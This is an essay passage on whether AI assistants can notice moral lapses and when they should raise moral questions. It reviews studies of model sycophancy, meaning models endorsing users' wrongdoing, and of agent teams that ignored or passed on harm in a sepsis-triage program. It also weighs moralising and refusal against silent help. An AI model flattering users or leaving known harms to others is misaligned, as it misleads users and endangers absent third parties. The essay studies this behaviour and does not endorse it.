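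An assistant that responds to the details of what a user writes isn't thoughtless in quite this way. But Zigon also complains that predictive systems repeat the past. Predictive policing programs send officers back to neighbourhoods that the police already watch closely, and the arrests there become data for the next prediction. A language model also learns from past human conduct. If most of the bookkeeping advice in its training data leaves out the overpaying customer, its answer to the shopkeeper may leave her out too.

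A system can also respond to the wrong details. Some American states now guide sentencing with questionnaires that estimate whether a person will reoffend, including questions about family, friends and neighbourhood. These use far more information about the individual than a mandatory minimum does, yet Zigon expects them to be even more unjust, because people would receive longer sentences for who they are. By his own standard, attunement therefore means responding only to the details that matter, and researchers can test much of this.

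### Reflection around the machine

Zigon's later theory also makes his question about machines slightly odd. In the 2024 book he says that ethics is not a property of human beings but arises between them, and between them and other things, even rocks, which have no capacity for empathy. The question is still compatible with the theory if a thing can take part in an ethical relation without being an ethical agent. A person can then have a moral breakdown while dealing with an AI system that doesn't detect it, much as people work through their troubles in a diary.

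*What is it between us?* (2026), which Luis Felipe Murillo wrote for a symposium on Zigon's book in the anthropology journal *HAU*, takes up this side of the theory. Murillo and his colleagues were studying how people interact with AI and were surprised to keep finding the book's themes, including concern for the other person, the problem of attunement with large language models, and algorithms that close off thought. He recommends relational ethics for such research and wants ethnographers to work between engineers and interpretive scholars. His account gives a reason to study what happens between user and assistant, but it is not evidence about what a model can detect.

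*And Then the Hammer Broke*, the essay on machine vision, likewise locates the reflection in people. It contrasts Heidegger's hammer with Thor's, which never fails its owner. Critics tend to picture surveillance cameras and military drones as hammers like Thor's. But to make a drone that kills an enemy, someone has to collect pictures of what an enemy looks like, label the heads and program the shot. The soldier who uses the drone can leave all this vague, but the essay argues that the builders can't, so their work may open them to moral reflection. The essay avoids calling the machine itself just or unjust.

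That is plausible for someone labelling the first hundred heads. By the ten-thousandth, the work may be as routine as giving change, and a company can divide it so that the person who draws the boxes never learns what they are for. The essay's claim that machine vision "remains transparent" also fits the labelled pictures better than the trained network, which even its builders find hard to interpret. People who use the finished system see none of this labour, so something else would have to cause any moral breakdown they experience.

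### Experience and performance

If attunement requires the machine to feel something or have something at stake, no number of good answers could establish it, because a system trained on human writing would produce the words of concern either way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, similarly concludes that current models lack moral competence if that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. But it recommends keeping that question separate from the study of what models produce in morally charged situations.

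*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A model might imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it, a difficulty that Haas and colleagues named the facsimile problem.

An experimenter can test whether an assistant responds to reasons, but not whether it has feelings. If an assistant tells the shopkeeper to look for the customer because she lost money, its advice should stay the same when the story moves from Tuesday to Friday, but change if he turns out to have put thirty of his own in the till that morning. An assistant that passed many such tests could detect the failure of a routine well enough to help the shopkeeper return the customer's money, whether or not it felt anything.

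Zigon could accept this and still refuse to call the assistant ethical. His condition would then concern what the machine is, and would no longer bear on whether it can tell that a user's routine has failed. Even self-questioning shows partly in behaviour, in whether a system checks its own work for harm and whether it changes course.

### Details that should and shouldn't matter

Models do respond to morally relevant details. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied the consequences of an act, the emotional force of the description and the closeness of the people involved, all of which affect human judgment. Nearly all of the 22 models tested shifted their choices significantly. This sensitivity isn't necessarily good, since a vivid description may deserve no extra weight. The researchers could also increase or decrease it by altering the models' internal activations,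 so developers have some control over how much context affects a model's choices.

Irrelevant details have a limited effect when a model only has to list what matters morally in a case. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on this task, using clearly written cases with morally irrelevant changes added. The changes affected how many features the models listed, but the features themselves stayed substantially the same.

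Verdicts are less steady. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum of everyday disputes that Yudkin and colleagues also used. A model rewrote each post in eleven ways meant to preserve the conflict, and two reviewers who checked a hundred of the rewrites agreed that all hundred did. Four other models then judged who was at fault, giving about 129,000 verdicts.

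| What the researchers changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or a stray sentence | 7.5% |
| A cue meant to persuade, such as "most people say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| The point of view, for example from "I" to "the main person" | 24.3% |

Trivial edits changed verdicts about as often as asking the same model the same question twice would. Changing the point of view altered verdicts much more often. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a shift from first to third person can affect how close the reader feels to the narrator, so some of these different verdicts may be defensible. Moving the instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5 per cent of verdicts on unaltered posts, which is harder to defend.

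One post came from a man who had questioned his anxious girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea. Three of the four models returned a verdict that nobody was at fault. When the post ended with him saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong, instead of asking whether he had, three of the four verdicts turned against him. The new ending added no facts about how he had treated her, and the shift against him was not simply flattery. Verdicts that spread the blame or found nobody at fault were generally the most likely to change, and these are the cases people are likely to find perplexing.

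The most telling result here came from a smaller sample of posts, which the researchers gave to the models without asking for a judgement. The share of responses that put the narrator alone at fault fell from 38 per cent to 9 per cent, and about a fifth gave no verdict. Most offered support and practical advice, even though people post on this forum to find out whether they were wrong. Another model sorted the free-form answers into verdicts, but the drop is too large to be explained by errors in that step, since human coders agreed with each other 89 per cent of the time on whether such an answer faulted the narrator.

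Ordinary users rarely tell an assistant to act as a judge, so a high score on labelled dilemmas may greatly overstate how often the assistant would raise a problem on its own. The result doesn't show whether the models missed the fault or detected it and didn't mention it. The user gets no warning in either case, but the two failures would need different remedies.

There is some evidence that models can at least tell hard cases from easy ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also examined three models that write out their reasoning before answering. In 46 per cent of these traces, the model went back over its conclusion or considered another reading of the case. When one model did this on a post, the others did it on the same post 85 per cent of the time, so the hesitation seems to depend mainly on the case. This is the closest these tests come to Arendt's "stop and think". It didn't make the verdicts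 more reliable, because the models agreed least on the posts they rechecked most. The posts were also already framed as dilemmas, unlike the shopkeeper's question about his books.

### Users who make excuses

An assistant can learn more from a conversation than from a single post because it can follow how someone's attitude changes. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated users in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*. They use "breakdown" to mean a failure by the assistant, such as repeating a refusal or contradicting its earlier advice, not an interruption in the user's moral life.

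The researchers built user profiles from 298 dialogues, most of them about wrongdoing or moral dilemmas, and had a language model play each user against five chatbots. In half of the 2,980 conversations, the user's feelings followed a script in which the user began tentatively, then blamed others, challenged the assistant, and finally grew weary and stopped caring. In Zigon's terms, many of these users are talking themselves out of a moral breakdown by the easier route, like a shopkeeper who decides that the customer can afford it.

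GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, failed at least once in 64 per cent of conversations without the script and in 77 per cent with it. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the figures were 79 and 91 per cent. In some failures, the assistant supported the user's excuse. When a user said that one vase didn't matter because stores are rich, an assistant conceded that it might not matter much before recommending responsible behaviour. In others, the assistant rejected the excuse outright. When a user said he had been under the influence of pills and asked whether he was to blame, the assistant told him only that illegal behaviour can never be justified. Neither reply addresses the question the user is trying to answer or avoid.

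These rates are probably too high to describe ordinary use. The simulated users were designed to be adversarial, and even without the emotional script, 84 per cent of conversations based on harmless situations contained a failure. A language model also did the labelling. Human coders approved 92 per cent of a sample of its labels, but their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was only fair. The increase under emotional pressure is more informative than the totals, because conversations with and without the script were labelled in the same way. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the four models that judged the Reddit posts were all available by early 2025, so neither study can show how often the models in use at the end of 2026 fail.

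Emotional-Llama is a version of Llama-3-8B trained further on emotional-support conversations. With GPT-4o as the judge, the extra training raised the model's empathy score from about 6.5 to 6.8 out of 10 and lowered its ethical guidance score from 6.6 to 6.4. With Google's Gemini 2.5 as the judge, empathy hardly changed, while ethical guidance fell from 7.2 to 6.7. A single pair of small models can't establish a general trade-off, but the result suggests that a machine can become more empathetic without becoming better at seeing what is wrong. Zigon would therefore need to say what empathic attunement includes besides empathy.

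### Agents that leave it to others

Newer models often work without a user in the conversation, as agents that write and run software. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below 1,000 dollars per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how many deaths to risk to save money.

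The teams usually let more patients go untreated than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points with two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Using a more capable model therefore doesn't reliably narrow the gap, and a model's gap on one task is a poor predictor of its gap on another.

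Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out where the teams went wrong. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they often never saw that it missed sick patients. When they did see the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering and trying to fix the harm statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between single agents and teams. The link was much weaker on the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

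The same model can detect a failure when it is given the whole job and miss it when it is given only an eighth. This is evidence that the ability to notice isn't a fixed property of a model, and it gives some support to Zigon's view that ethics depends on relations. People show a similar pattern. The researchers borrow the term "diffusion of responsibility" from psychologists' studies of bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. An agent that sticks to its assigned part is often doing what its instructions require, and one that rewrote other agents' work whenever it had doubts would cause different problems.

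Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. The written document on its own hardly affected how often agents tested the program or found harm, though it seems to have made them more cautious in their separate parts. Assigning responsibility did change how often they looked for harm, which is self-questioning in the behavioural sense.

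An assistant working with one person could leave things to others in the same way, by treating the books as its job and the customer as the shopkeeper's responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't study that arrangement, and safety was one of their agents' explicit goals from the start. A closer test would give assistants matched pairs of ordinary requests that never mention ethics. The records would show a customer overpaying in one request and an innocent surplus in the other. Researchers would count how often the assistant mentioned the overpayment without being asked, and how often it voiced suspicion of the shopkeeper when the thirty was his own.

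## What AI agreement and AI questioning do to people's moral reflection

The shopkeeper might leave out the bookkeeping and tell the assistant that he saw the customer's mistake, kept her thirty and feels uneasy about it. The assistant could reply that she should have checked her change, or it could ask what he would say to her if she came back tomorrow. Agreement would presumably help him stop thinking about her, while a question would keep him thinking. Since 2025, researchers have tested both kinds of reply on thousands of people.

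Hardly any of the experiments measure whether people ask themselves if they could act differently, which is what matters for Zigon's theory. Researchers usually ask what people now believe or intend, or how much they liked the chatbot. But people can change their minds without much thought, or think hard without changing them.

### Agreement and making amends

*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of giving accurate answers or sound advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven language models endorsed what users had done or planned about 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum of everyday disputes, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

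They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply, which either backed them or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves. The table compares participants who received agreement with those who received criticism.

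| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The tone of the reply and its supposed source made no significant difference to these two ratings. The October 2025 preprint included only two experiments, with 1,604 participants, and the version *Science* published in March 2026 includes all three. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. After criticism, 75 per cent of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent after agreement. The letters were the closest measure of behaviour in this research, which otherwise measured beliefs, intentions and satisfaction.

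Participants rated replies that agreed with them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. They often described the model as "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view.

The people in the live chat discussed past conflicts, which most had presumably thought about already. The results therefore don't show that agreement closes a moral breakdown before the person has thought. Criticism may instead have reopened a question that agreement left closed. The live chat also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap could therefore come from agreement making people surer, from criticism making them doubt themselves, or from both.

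In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, talking with an agreeable chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than talking with the neutral one did. Over three weeks, agreement also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to admit that one may be wrong. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these results suggest that criticism accounts for a good part of the gap they found.

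The same project contains the best evidence that agreement can make a question feel settled. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those whose chatbot had agreed with them felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough. This effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a measure of how much people differ from one another. They also expected to have to work harder to be understood. In the three-week study, people with the agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others.

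So the AI's agreement may have less effect on what the shopkeeper thinks that evening than on whether he mentions the customer to his wife, who might tell him to give the money back. This is a guess, because the researchers measured how people felt about such conversations, not whether they had them.

### When agreement does less harm

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of thirty, which included sharing money with a stranger, contributing to a common fund and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to nobody.

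The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without one. This effect didn't differ significantly between moral decisions and the others. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect, but people still ended up no further apart than they did with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted that AI advice would push people apart.

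This experiment measured actual choices, which makes it stronger evidence than a rating of intentions, but it covers a different situation. Someone deciding how much to give a stranger can use an argument she hadn't thought of, even if it comes with praise, but someone who has quarrelled with her sister wants to know who was right, and the chatbot has heard only her side. In the live chat that Cheng and colleagues ran, the sycophantic model was also instructed to treat the user's conduct as justified, and its replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. Agreement probably does the most harm when it leaves out that perspective.

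The two lines of work also seem to conflict over what users want. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 per cent wanted to keep talking to the agreeable one. They chose it mostly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to, and didn't think its advice was more useful. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if people like about as much approval as chatbots already give. Companies would then have little reason to change that amount.

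Warning users about sycophancy doesn't solve the problem. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but had no reliable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. It gave them information about the chatbot, but none about the other person in the conflict.

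### Designing an interruption

The idea of an assistant that interrupts its user on purpose is older than chatbots. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, applied to software Heidegger's idea that people usually notice a tool only when it fails. They extended this idea to the commitments people make to one another, which also go mostly unnoticed until something breaks down. They concluded that designers should anticipate where breakdowns will occur and what users can do about them. Flores's company sold an email program, the Coordinator, that asked people to mark messages as requests, offers or promises, so that everyone could see when a promise was overdue.

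Winograd and Flores were preparing for breakdowns that would happen anyway, but later designers began to cause them deliberately. In 2005 Phoebe Sengers and colleagues proposed "reflective design", which uses technology to make people question values they normally take for granted, including those built into the technology. Gorichanaz (2022), in *Designing a Future Worth Wanting*, connects such work with virtue ethics and notes that designers have mostly studied habits without asking whether they are good, much as Zigon does.

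The simplest form of deliberate interruption is *friction*, which slows or complicates an action. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes earlier proposals for "microboundaries", small obstacles that interrupt automatic behaviour, and reports that prompting people to think about accuracy can improve the quality of the news they share. A bookkeeping program could make the shopkeeper wait ten seconds before he enters the thirty as a surplus. The wait would give him no guidance on whether he should, and he might spend it thinking about something else.

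A moral adviser, by contrast, gives a verdict, for example that the money belongs to the customer. Philosophers have proposed systems in which users rank their own values and the machine works out what follows. A Catholic could choose an adviser that Catholic experts had set up. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that users of these systems only accept or reject the result. They needn't understand how it follows from their values, and they have little reason to question those values.

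Lara and Deckers propose an assistant modelled on Socrates, who saw himself as helping others bring out their own knowledge. The user answers first. The assistant then checks the facts, asks what the key words mean, points out gaps in the reasoning and says where the answer departs from common opinion or the main ethical theories. The user has the final word. One of their models is an older teaching program about Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who wanted doctors to stop treating him. It repeatedly asked students whether to grant his wish, then showed them interviews with his mother, lawyer and doctor that might change their minds. Lara's later paper, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), argues that AI could improve people morally only by strengthening their capacity to decide for themselves.

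Besides asking questions, the proposed assistant would "require" users to change judgments that rest on factual errors, warn them when they were too tired to think well and advise them on carrying out their decision. Choosing which weakness to point out also steers the user. If the assistant asks the shopkeeper how much the customer will miss the money, he may reach a different answer than if it asks whose money it is. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent bias towards any ethical theory, but they don't explain how to choose a neutral question. They also thought that computers had no moral sensitivity, so it is hard to see how their assistant would choose what to ask.

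### What happens when AI gives a verdict

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which people received advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice came with or without an argument and was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unspecified moral adviser. It influenced people even when it gave no reason. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues, which found that people seldom adopted AI moral advice that came with a bad justification. The two findings are compatible, because people may reject advice that gives a bad reason but accept advice that gives none. Someone who adopts a verdict without a reason changes their opinion with very little reflection.

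Longer conversations can have effects that last for weeks. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences, and had 124 people each discuss twenty dilemmas with one of them. Afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they relied on rules and by 0.98 in how much they relied on consequences. Two weeks later, without the chatbot, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

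Lyu and colleagues believe that participants had internalised the principles, but some may have remembered their answers because they judged the same twenty dilemmas each time. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to opinions on public policy, so memory is less likely to be the whole explanation. Neither experiment shows whether people had weighed the principle or just picked it up from twenty consecutive conversations.

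In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot argued for leniency if someone rated an act above the middle of a nine-point scale, and for strictness if they rated it below. Severe ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes were still there two weeks later.

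The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, which is a weakness in the design because extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer twice. The researchers report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation, but their main comparison can't, because ratings of the scenarios that participants didn't discuss in moral terms started near the middle on average. Participants found this chatbot and a neutral one equally likeable and convincing, from which the researchers infer that participants didn't notice the influence, but that is indirect evidence at best. The chatbot had a weak and inconsistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish wrongdoers, so changing people's opinion of an act may do little to change what they want done about it.

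The largest study of later conduct is the UK AI Security Institute's *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. So did nearly 60 per cent of the control group, who had talked about hobbies, which suggests that much of the 75 per cent reflects a general willingness to try what a chatbot suggests. Even among people with very serious problems, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice. The personal advice made no lasting difference to well-being compared with the chat about hobbies. The study relied on self-reports and didn't single out moral advice, so it shows that people act on what an assistant tells them but not that they reflect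 on it first.

Lyu's experiments and both of Ibrahim's projects also used GPT-4o for their chatbots. Newer models may be more persuasive or better at mentioning opposing views.

### What happens when AI asks questions

The most direct test of Socratic questioning is about politics. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,173 Americans to discuss a contested policy, such as police use of live facial recognition in public, in groups of three. Beforehand, some talked for seven minutes to a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and to help them state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others got the same questions as a writing exercise, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

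Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot then had better discussions. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups on an index of justification, respect and effort to find common ground, and 0.27 higher than the groups that had reflected in writing. The benefit was greatest where members disagreed. Answering written questions helped much less than talking to a chatbot that followed up on the answers, and improved only the messages of the people who felt best prepared.

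Participants who had talked to the chatbot also reported more empathy with their opponents. They changed their opinions after the reflection, whereas the others changed theirs after the group discussion. This timing is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring reflection, because the chatbot group changed their minds before another participant had argued with them.

These results call for caution because Google's Gemma model both asked the questions and graded the discussions, and people who have just talked to a model may write in a way that the same model scores highly. Li and colleagues checked the grades against a second model and against human judgments of 108 messages, which reduces this worry. The discussion also began almost immediately, so the study measured people's conduct only over the next few minutes. All the participants knew they had come to think about a policy,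 so the study provides little evidence about someone who has asked for help with bookkeeping.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot for reflecting on career decisions. The researchers predicted that participants the chatbot pressed most often to decide would keep more options open and feel more torn by other people's opinions. Neither happened among the 107 people who used it, although 91 per cent found the activities at least somewhat engaging. Satisfaction with a reflective exercise is therefore poor evidence that it changed how people think about a decision.

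Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that questions explained why their participants' choices moved together. The number of facts and opposing arguments the chatbot supplied predicted the effect, but the number of questions it asked and the length of the chat did not. These are only correlations, and the chatbot wasn't designed to be Socratic. But they raise the possibility, awkward for Lara and Deckers, that people may gain more from hearing what they have missed than from examining what they already think. The shopkeeper, for example, may gain more from learning that the customer seemed confused all week than from being asked about fairness.

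The evidence on friction comes mostly from outside ethics. *When Friction Helps* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a game on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, either with or without having to confirm their moves. They strongly preferred playing without confirmation and believed they did better that way, but their moves were worse, scoring 0.647 on average compared with 0.698 with confirmation. If moral friction works similarly, a company that removes every interruption its users dislike may remove useful ones too. More friction isn't always better, though. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and were burdened when there was too much.

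### Losing the skill of moral judgment

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that people who hand over their moral decisions will get worse at making them, which she calls *moral deskilling*. Her worry rests on an account of virtue in which, as Gorichanaz summarises it, people become good mainly by acting well and understanding why, but also need practice in examining themselves and noticing what matters morally around them. Lara and Deckers use this worry to argue against machines that give moral verdicts. They say that if such a machine stopped working, its users might decide little better than they did before they had it.

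None of the experiments tests this. The longest lasted about three weeks, and a skill that takes years to learn would probably take longer than that to fade. In the follow-ups by Lyu and Teng, people judged without the chatbot, but the results show that its influence lasted, not that anyone had become less able to judge. Li and colleagues cite research on reasoning in general, rather than moral reasoning in particular, that links reliance on AI to weaker critical thinking. They add that the outcome seems to depend on how people use it.

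People have delegated moral questions for a very long time, as some of the Muslims whom Morgan Clarke met did by following religious rules to the letter. Perhaps they lost some skill as a result, but they still had to recognise for themselves when a rule applied, in a canteen or an office, because a rule comes with no reminder for someone who overlooks it.

The worry about Socratic assistants is more serious than Lara and Deckers allow. Their assistant exercises the user's reasoning but takes over some of the noticing, because it picks out the doubtful assumption and decides what to ask about. If the Dreyfus brothers are right that ethical expertise consists largely in seeing what a situation calls for, noticing is the part users most need to practise. A shopkeeper who answers an assistant's good questions every evening may become very good at explaining why the money was the customer's,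 but he still has to notice the moral question by himself when the next customer hands him a fifty.

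## When an assistant should simply help and when it should raise a moral question

The shopkeeper can practise noticing moral questions only if his assistant leaves some of them for him to find. But when he misses one, a customer may be harmed. So even an assistant that detected every moral question would have to decide each time whether to raise it.

The till is an easy case, because few people would defend keeping the thirty. A reference letter is harder. Suppose a care home manager asks an assistant to write a warm, one-page reference for Daniel, a care worker applying to another home. The notes she pastes in describe him as patient, popular with residents and willing to cover shifts at short notice. They also record that twice last spring he gave a resident medicine without writing it down, so the next shift could have given it again. Her list of points for the letter leaves this out,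 and she doesn't explain why.

### Four replies to one request

The assistant can help without comment, help and mention a moral consideration, ask a question first, or decline openly. Mentioning and asking are *reflection prompts*, which are anything an assistant says that invites the user to consider a moral question they did not raise. A refusal that gives a moral reason is also a reflection prompt.

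| Reply | What the manager receives | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Help silently | A warm letter that leaves out the medicine records | Nobody thinks about the residents of the new home |
| Help and mention a consideration | The same letter, with a sentence below it about the two unrecorded doses | She finds the remark insulting, or sends the letter without reading it |
| Ask a question first | A question about whether the letter should cover the doses | She has to wait, and explain something she settled months ago |
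| Decline openly | A plain statement that the assistant won't write the letter as requested | Daniel loses a reference he deserves, or she gets the same letter elsewhere |

Helping without raising the moral question still takes some care. The assistant can truthfully praise Daniel's patience and not mention medicine. But warm references often call people meticulous, and a model trained on such letters may add the word unprompted. That would turn the manager's omission into a false statement, which she might not notice.

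A mention takes only a few seconds of her time, since she already has the letter. She already knows that honesty matters in references, so it is more useful for the assistant to point out that her notes record two missed entries, which she may have forgotten. It can add that the new home may want to know about them before it lets Daniel handle medicine alone.

Asking first makes sense when the answer would change the letter. If she replies that Daniel retrained in June and has kept perfect records since, the assistant can suggest a sentence saying so, which would be fair to him and useful to the new home. If the assistant would write the same letter whatever she answered, the question only makes her justify herself.

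Refusing to write the letter at all is too strong here, because the assistant knows very little and most of what she wants to write is true. If the new home had asked in writing about medication errors and she wanted to answer that there were none, the assistant would be right to refuse to write that answer, but it could still write the rest.

### Reasons to write the letter without comment

The manager worked with Daniel, and the assistant has only half a page of notes. She may know that both lapses happened on nights when he was covering two floors alone, or she may already have phoned the new home about them. If the Dreyfus brothers are right about ethical expertise, someone who has supervised care workers for years may have weighed all this without being able to explain it in a request. If the assistant commented, it would then be mistaking good judgment for thoughtlessness.

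The assistant may also misread the conventions of her trade. Where nearly every reference is full of praise, readers take a single criticism as a hint of something worse. A letter that mentioned two missed entries could give the new home a less accurate idea of Daniel than one that left them out. Other employers confirm only dates and job titles. A model trained on references of every kind may not identify which convention applies.

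Lecturing annoys the manager and also gives her a reason to withhold information. If the assistant comments whenever her notes mention a fault, she can avoid the comments by pasting in only the praise. The assistant would then lack the information it needs to notice a serious problem later. This is a guess about users, but people commonly deal with a moralising colleague the same way.

A moral comment can also take the place of the user's own thinking, particularly if she assumes the assistant knows the rules on references better than she does. *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examines the broader risk. It analysed 1.5 million conversations to see how often AI undermines people's own judgment about their beliefs, values or actions. An assistant that says nothing about the doses at least leaves the judgment to her,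 but it doesn't help her make it.

### Reasons to raise the question

Respect for the manager's judgment is a better reason for the assistant to stay silent when she alone bears the risk. Here, the residents of the new home will depend on a letter they won't see, and nobody in the conversation speaks for them. Løgstrup would recognise the situation, because the manager has some power over people who can't insist that she use it well.

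But Daniel is absent too. He might lose the job over a remark about the doses, and he has no chance to explain what happened on those nights. The assistant therefore has reason to consider every absent person who could be harmed, and it can do so by suggesting that the letter mention both the lapses and whatever he has done since. If it considers only the residents, it may push the manager towards a letter that is unfair to him.

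An assistant has more reason to raise a moral question when the user already shows doubt. Suppose she writes, "I suppose I should leave out the medicine thing?" She has begun to ask herself the question, so addressing it would hardly interrupt her. If the assistant delivers the letter without comment, she may reasonably take that as a yes, and agreement from a chatbot can leave people feeling that they have talked a matter through. She might also phrase things this way out of habit. Since the assistant can't tell, it does better to answer her in a sentence than to begin a Socratic dialogue.

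Sometimes the convention itself is the problem. For example, the care homes in one town might routinely write glowing references for staff they want to get rid of. Every manager knows the custom and follows it without thinking, and each home passes its risks on to the next. An assistant that defers to local norms would help keep the custom going. Zigon's theory gives no reason to defer, because embodied morality need not be good.

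Yet an assistant that challenges customs has to rely on somebody's view of which customs are unjust. If that view comes from the developer, one company gains influence over how people in many trades and countries treat each other. The assistant can reduce this problem, though not remove it, by pointing out who is worse off because of a custom instead of condemning it. The manager might have a good answer, or she might never have thought about the town's references from the residents' point of view.

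### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI, which publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave, has long been wary of moralising. The superseded *Model Spec* (2025) made as many rules as possible into defaults that context could override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, the company said it did not want to adjudicate morality through its models.

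OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 because, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The manager's request is one of these, since she left the doses off her list and gave no other instruction about them.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length a passage from the revised Spec on this kind of gap. OpenAI rejects two approaches. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims at immediate approval, is least useful where people failed to foresee something. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately.

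OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise such considerations when appropriate and "help the user reflect", but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. For the reference letter, this seems to favour briefly mentioning the doses to the manager or asking her about them. It rules out adding them to the letter without telling her because the model predicts she would want them there if she thought about it.

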